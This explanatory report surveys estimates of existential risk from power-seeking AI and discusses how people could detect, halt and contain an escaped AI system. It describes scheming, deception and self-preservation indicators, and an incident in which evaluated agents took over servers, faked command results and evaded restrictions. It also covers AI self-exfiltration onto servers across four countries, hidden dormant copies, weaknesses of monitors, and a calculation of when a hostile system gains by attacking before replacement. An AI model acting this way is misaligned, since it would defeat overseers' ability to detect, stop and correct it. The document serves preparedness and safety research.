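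A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, so Carlsmith treats the product of their probabilities as a lower bound. Three independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 5% chance, would together give about a 14% chance of catastrophe. His estimate also leaves out gradual disempowerment.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a related objection, that the argument is built from steps that have to go wrong when it could be built from steps that have to go right. Suppose that lasting safety requires four things, such as a reliable method of alignment and its use by every developer, and that each has an 80% chance if the others are in place. Multiplying these gives a 41% chance of safety and a 59% chance of failure. Here, the same habit of giving every step a moderate probability makes the risk look large.

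In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to the 5% total because it means being about 95% confident that there will be no such disaster, which seemed to him far too confident. Carlsmith answers critics of the method by saying that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions.

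The arithmetic can also make guesses look like measurements. Carlsmith calls his numbers subjective and unstable. Lowering his figures for the third, fourth and fifth premises by 15 percentage points each would give an answer of 1.5%, and raising them by the same amount would give 12%. The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling on a number.

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, about the same premises. Carlsmith described their May 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. They gave the first three premises 80%, 90% and 58%, all higher than his own figures, but gave the last three only 25%, 5% and 40%. Taken together, these answers made them twice as confident as Carlsmith that people would have both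 the means and the motive to build dangerous systems, but about 50 times less confident that this would end in catastrophe.

The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2%, but when they estimated the whole risk directly, they said 1%. The gap is consistent with the suspicion that multiplying gives answers that are too low, but it could also arise because the medians for separate premises need not multiply to the median for the whole, even if every forecaster is consistent. Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters' view, partly because they have less of a track record on questions about the distant future.

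### What AI researchers said

The largest survey to ask researchers about these risks took place in autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading venues in the previous year. Each participant received one of three questions, chosen at random, about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

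| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The question about control is closest to the threat of an uncontrolled superintelligence, and its median was twice that of the others. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause such an outcome, so this narrower question should have received lower answers. The samples are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

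Wording affected other answers even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they put the date at 2116. Grace and colleagues also describe an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other rare events.

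Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Of 11 traits that some leading systems might have by 2043, taking actions to gain power was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than even odds.

Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so the results could be skewed if worried researchers replied at a different rate from others. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question as the first in the table, and their median answer was about 50%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Experts in AI are also not necessarily experts in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had limited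 exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

### What forecasters said

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion did not close this gap, though one participant later wrote that their group had hardly argued. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

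The Forecasting Research Institute then arranged a longer debate between 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse of population or economic output lasting a million years, so a world in which people lived comfortably under the permanent control of an AI system would not have counted.

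More recent forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives its panel's estimates, collected between 19 May and 10 June, of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 5% and 10% if AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

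The same experts estimated a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no further precautions. This is weak evidence about how likely people are to lose control permanently, because the question covered people misusing AI as well as AI acting against people's wishes, and a loss of $100 billion, less than Hurricane Katrina cost, was enough to count as a catastrophe.

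### Forecasters underestimated AI's abilities

Forecasters have a poor recent record on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, for example, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026.

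Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had put the chance of the score AI reached on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, at 25%, and superforecasters had put it at 7.2%. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median predictions for several benchmarks in 2025 were close to the actual results, although forecasters underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points.

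These errors concern what AI can do, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's premises already thought very capable systems were likely. Even if they had been certain of the first two premises, the product of their figures would have been only 0.3%. They could be just as wrong about the later premises, but their mistakes about capability do not show that they are.

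Faster progress could still matter because it leaves people less time to respond. By the 2026 panel's estimates, someone who expected slow progress and is now convinced it will be rapid should raise their estimate for 2100 from about 2% to 10%.

### Where people stand

Grey and Segerie list estimates by well-known people, including more than 95% for Yudkowsky, 46% for Christiano, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. These numbers do not all measure the same risk. Christiano's 46%, from 2023, was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an estimate of 10–25%, which includes the risk of people misusing AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, is listed at 10–20%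 here and at 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He has said his own estimate is above 50%, but he gives a lower one because other experts disagree.

MIRI's researchers are nearly certain of this outcome if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. If Carlsmith's first two premises are true, the other four would each need a probability of about 99% for the overall probability to reach 95%. MIRI's researchers think this is reasonable because they believe that training gives developers little control over a system's goals, and that people could not defeat a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with theirs. These beliefs concern Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, respectively.

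Bengio and colleagues write in the International AI Safety Report that experts disagree widely. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it is fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Carlsmith's view is close to that of the last group, though he warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it.

Sceptics reject different parts of the argument. LeCun disputes the third premise because he thinks that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate and that engineers can build limits into a system's objectives. Thorstad doubts that systems would want power so much that they would disempower humanity to get it, which bears on the fourth and fifth premises. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, also dispute these two because they expect slow adoption and ordinary safeguards to keep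 failures from growing that large. The superforecasters objected mainly to the fifth. Someone who is confident that people would contain superintelligence can therefore expect it within a few years and still put the risk near 1%.

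## Could people regain control, and at what cost?

If an AI system runs only on its developer's computers, people can probably stop it within an hour or so with little harm, provided they realise they need to. If it has spread across several countries or operates the power stations people rely on, regaining control could mean shutting down services that keep people alive. The amount of harm depends mainly on how early people notice the problem and how well they have prepared.

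### Warning signs

Intelligence agencies list the signs that would come before an attack and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They propose seven indicators:

- Scheming: secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users, or coordinating with other AI systems to get around human control.
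- Deception: systematically giving people false beliefs, including by leaving things out.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what people have allowed.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations.
- Drift: gradually becoming less aligned while in use.

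Their warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 1, these behaviours appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 is a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, corrections no longer work and people have few ways left to contain the damage.

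The attack on Hugging Face, five months after the Institute published this scale, is hard to place on it. The agents were in an evaluation, which fits Level 1, but they also took over servers without permission, faked command results and harmed another company, which fits much of Level 4. The scale would be easier to use if it rated how serious an incident was separately from where it began.

The warning levels also reflect only what people have noticed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave time to respond. But a superintelligent system that hid its aims could keep the warning level low until very late, so a low level would be weak evidence of safety.

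### Confirming the problem

When a warning sign appears, someone has to decide whether it is an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, found no clear thresholds for deciding this. It adds that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that people can modify and run open models without anyone monitoring them. The report recommends that governments and developers agree on criteria for detecting a loss of control, and that developers regularly rehearse their emergency procedures. It also recommends that governments consider mandatory incident reporting and that they protect whistleblowers.

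False alarms make it hard to decide when to intervene. Suppose one job in 10,000 at a developer is a real escape attempt, and a monitor flags 90% of real attempts and 1% of harmless jobs. Out of 100,000 jobs, it will flag 9 real attempts and about 1,000 harmless jobs, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Those odds justify pausing a single job, which does little harm, but not cutting off a country's electricity.

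Officials may also not know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In a real attack, officials might at first suspect another country or a criminal gang. If they retaliated against a country that wasn't responsible, they could start a war while the AI system continued its attack.

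### Halting a model on its developer's computers

Developers already have some ways to stop their own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains that the software running the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output. After a stop order, this check fails, but that can take up to 35 seconds because the software temporarily stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, all requests for output fail until it works again. The system covers all of OpenAI's research on its most advanced models.

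Noticing a problem and deciding what to do can take much longer than 35 seconds. Fortune reported that, under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and must pause the job if they cannot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically, without waiting for staff to decide, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

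A halt system is useful only if someone or something detects the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten.

Control Room also cannot stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers, because that copy would never send it a permission request. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. They could also stop stolen copies, but only copies running on such chips. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would have to become much harder to circumvent, and that countries would have to agree to put it in all cutting-edge AI chips.

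### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher's plan, published in May 2026, is the most detailed one for what to do after an escape. He first separates cases in which regaining control is impossible from those in which it is extremely costly. If it is impossible, no response can help, so people can only try to prevent such cases by preparing in advance. If it is extremely costly, the right response depends on whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

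An adversarial case is an active loss of control. Accidental cases include passive loss of control as people come to depend on AI, and fast chain reactions between AI systems, similar to the flash crash.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic cut-offs that people set up in advance and can easily reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. If a breaker fails, it should disconnect the system. Disconnecting works because an accident usually stops once the connection that caused it is broken.

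An adversary could use the reset to try again. For adversarial cases, he therefore proposes an escalation ladder, borrowed from nuclear strategy. People take increasingly severe steps, each approved by a higher authority, and keep every step in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

He divides both kinds of response into three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

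| Class | Adversarial: stepped escalation | Accidental: circuit breakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: at most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system | Automatic kill switches, limits on the speed of automated decisions, points where a person must approve |
| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutting down groups of data centres and parts of networks, with international help | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
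| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off power and factories, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally a poor fit for Class 2, because a false alarm could cause a catastrophe. He makes a possible exception for cases where the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond.

An accident may be hard to tell from an attack while it is happening, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his plan does not cover this problem. Mistaking an attack for an accident could be more dangerous than the reverse. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations after repairs in July, its agents got around the restrictions again within a day. A cautious rule would be to pause the system automatically in either case, but to treat it as an adversary when deciding whether to restart it.

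He also suggests using a class of measures only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measures would cause. Expected damage is a better guide here than damage so far, which would lead to action far too late if the system were still spreading. Suppose a shutdown would cost $500 billion and, if the threat is real, prevent a $10 trillion loss. It is then worth ordering if the threat has more than a 5% chance of being real, even if the system has done almost no harm yet.

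### A system on servers in four countries

Suppose an AI system escapes from a data centre in the United States and copies itself onto 1,000 rented servers. Of these, 500 are in the United States, 300 in Germany, 150 in India and 50 in a country whose government refuses to help.

While the system was still in the first data centre, the developer could have contained it with Class 0 measures. Gruetzemacher calls the short period just after an escape the "self-exfiltration window". During this period, even a very capable system still depends on a few machines that people can identify.

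Stopping 1,000 servers in four countries would take Class 1 measures. Cloud companies would have to find and disconnect the right servers. If they couldn't tell which customers were really the AI, they might have to shut down whole regions, including computers that hospitals and banks use. Timing would also matter, because if the United States cut off its servers on Monday and Germany waited until Thursday, the AI would have three days to move.

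Even if the three willing governments acted at the same moment, 50 copies would remain. If those copies doubled every week, there would be 1,000 again in just over four weeks. The three governments could try to persuade the fourth to help, block network traffic from its territory, or disable the servers by force. Gruetzemacher writes that no country could manage a widely distributed incident without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty.

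No publicly known agreement settles who could order a shutdown like this. The UN Security Council can require countries to interrupt communications in response to a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order, and governments would still have to carry it out. US lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But a US law cannot require a foreign government to switch off servers. Gruetzemacher proposes that countries negotiate procedures for simultaneous shutdowns before they need them.

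If the copies had also taken over power stations and robot factories, governments might consider Class 2 measures. Gruetzemacher warns that these would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve them for cases where people were about to lose control over their future.

### Drastic global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States might do alone, at short notice, about a hostile AI system that had spread around the world. It covers three options that might have global reach.

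The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which causes surges in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. A windowless building with metal siding also reduces the pulse about tenfold. The attack could therefore wreck power grids while many data centres survived, and people might need that electricity more than the AI did. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

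Shutting down the internet would disrupt banking, emergency services and the control of infrastructure. It would also be difficult, because the internet has no central switch. Twelve organisations, nine of them based on US territory, run the main servers that help computers turn website names into numerical addresses. If those servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI system could store the addresses. Governments could also physically disconnect the internet's busiest junctions. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 busiest, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. The system could still use private networks and satellites, and its existing copies would remain. People would have to find those copies without using the internet.

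The third option is to release other AI programs against the hostile system. Some would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power that it needs. Others, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer AI", would search for copies of the hostile system and delete them. Their main advantage would be computing power, because people could give them whole data centres while the hostile system might have to scavenge for computers. But a hunter with strict limits might be too weak to win, and one without such limits might itself escape control. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than the other two options, but highly speculative.

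He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, so preventing this situation is essential. This conclusion applies to a system that is already everywhere and can keep running without human maintainers. Where people can identify particular targets, he thinks more limited measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, would probably be better.

### Removing every copy and rebuilding

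Containment stops a system from acting freely, but it may leave copies behind. If people have a 99% chance of finding and deleting each of 1,000 copies, about 10 will be left. Even at 99.99%, they have about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one. Gruetzemacher warns that a system could hide dormant copies that restart when the news suggests people are relaxing restrictions.

Criminal software has come back after a similar effort. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers, and that April they deleted the software from victims' machines. Emotet reappeared in November. Its operators needed time to rebuild, whereas a hidden copy of an AI model might start work immediately.

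The surest way to stop the AI from returning would be to keep networks disconnected or replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had been close to existential. A hidden system would probably do nothing noticeable, and people would face enormous pressure to reconnect. He suggests restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" until checks are complete, but no check can prove that every copy has been removed.

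People would have to repair the damage done by the containment measures as well as by the AI system. Gruetzemacher thinks losing digital services for only days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on them. He would judge a recovery partly by whether people can still govern themselves and change course afterwards. A government that restored electricity quickly by giving one company permanent control of the grid would do badly by this standard.

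### Preparing beforehand

Stix and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which uses of AI are high-stakes, such as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research itself. For each of these, developers and operators should study how one failure could spread to other systems, and they should also limit the AI's access. At a water company, for example, an AI might read every sensor and suggest changes but be unable to open a valve.

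Stix and colleagues expect competition to weaken such limits over time. This could lead to what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough capability, resources, access and permissions that a single malfunction could cause a catastrophe. Years without an accident would not prove that this state was safe. With a 1% chance of such a malfunction each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40%. They therefore recommend avoiding or delaying this state, and preparing several layers of protection and an emergency plan in case it arrives anyway.

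Manual fallbacks make it easier to switch an AI off. Gruetzemacher proposes giving every large power source a physical shutdown control that nobody can bypass over a network, and requiring two people on site to restart it. Staff also need to know how to work without the AI. When criminals locked the computers of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, some of its plants kept running by hand, partly because retired workers who remembered the old methods came back to help. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars. In 20 years there may be no such workers left, so companies would have to hold regular drills.

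Stocks of food, medicine and fuel would reduce the harm from a shutdown, and so could make leaders more willing to order one. If stocks cut the cost of the $500 billion shutdown to $100 billion, a 1% chance that the threat was real would be enough to justify ordering it, instead of 5%. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He says no country has acted on that research, though some keep food reserves for more ordinary emergencies. Switzerland, for instance, requires companies to hold several months' supply of staples such as sugar and rice.

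### Would resilience deter a superintelligent system?

Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations could also deter a hostile system. If people can survive a shutdown, their threat to order one is more credible, and the system has less reason to expect a takeover to succeed. One objection is that a superintelligent system would not reveal itself until it was confident of winning, so better defences might only make it wait longer.

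But waiting is risky for the system too, because its developer may replace it. Suppose an attack would have a 60% chance of success today and an 80% chance in a year, but there is a 30% chance that the developer replaces the system before then. Waiting gives it a 56% chance overall, so it does slightly better by acting now. If stronger defences cut its chance today to 20%, it does better to wait, so the defences delay an attack but may not prevent one.

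If a system has a 90% chance of being replaced within the year, waiting gives it only an 8% chance of winning. Acting today gives it a 20% chance, so a system that cares only about winning would act today. Gruetzemacher also expects that a system facing replacement might take large risks. Even a failed attempt could do great damage, but it would reveal the threat while people could still respond.

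Deterrence in the strict sense works only if the system has something to lose. If it could get 30% of what it wants by leaving people in charge, a 20% chance of getting everything would not be worth taking. A system that gets nothing it wants under human control has no such reason to hold back.

A system that waits could also weaken people's defences, because years of cheap, reliable service would give them little reason to keep paying for manual drills and stockpiles. These measures are therefore most useful if the law requires them even when nothing has gone wrong for years, and if the AI has no part in deciding whether they continue.
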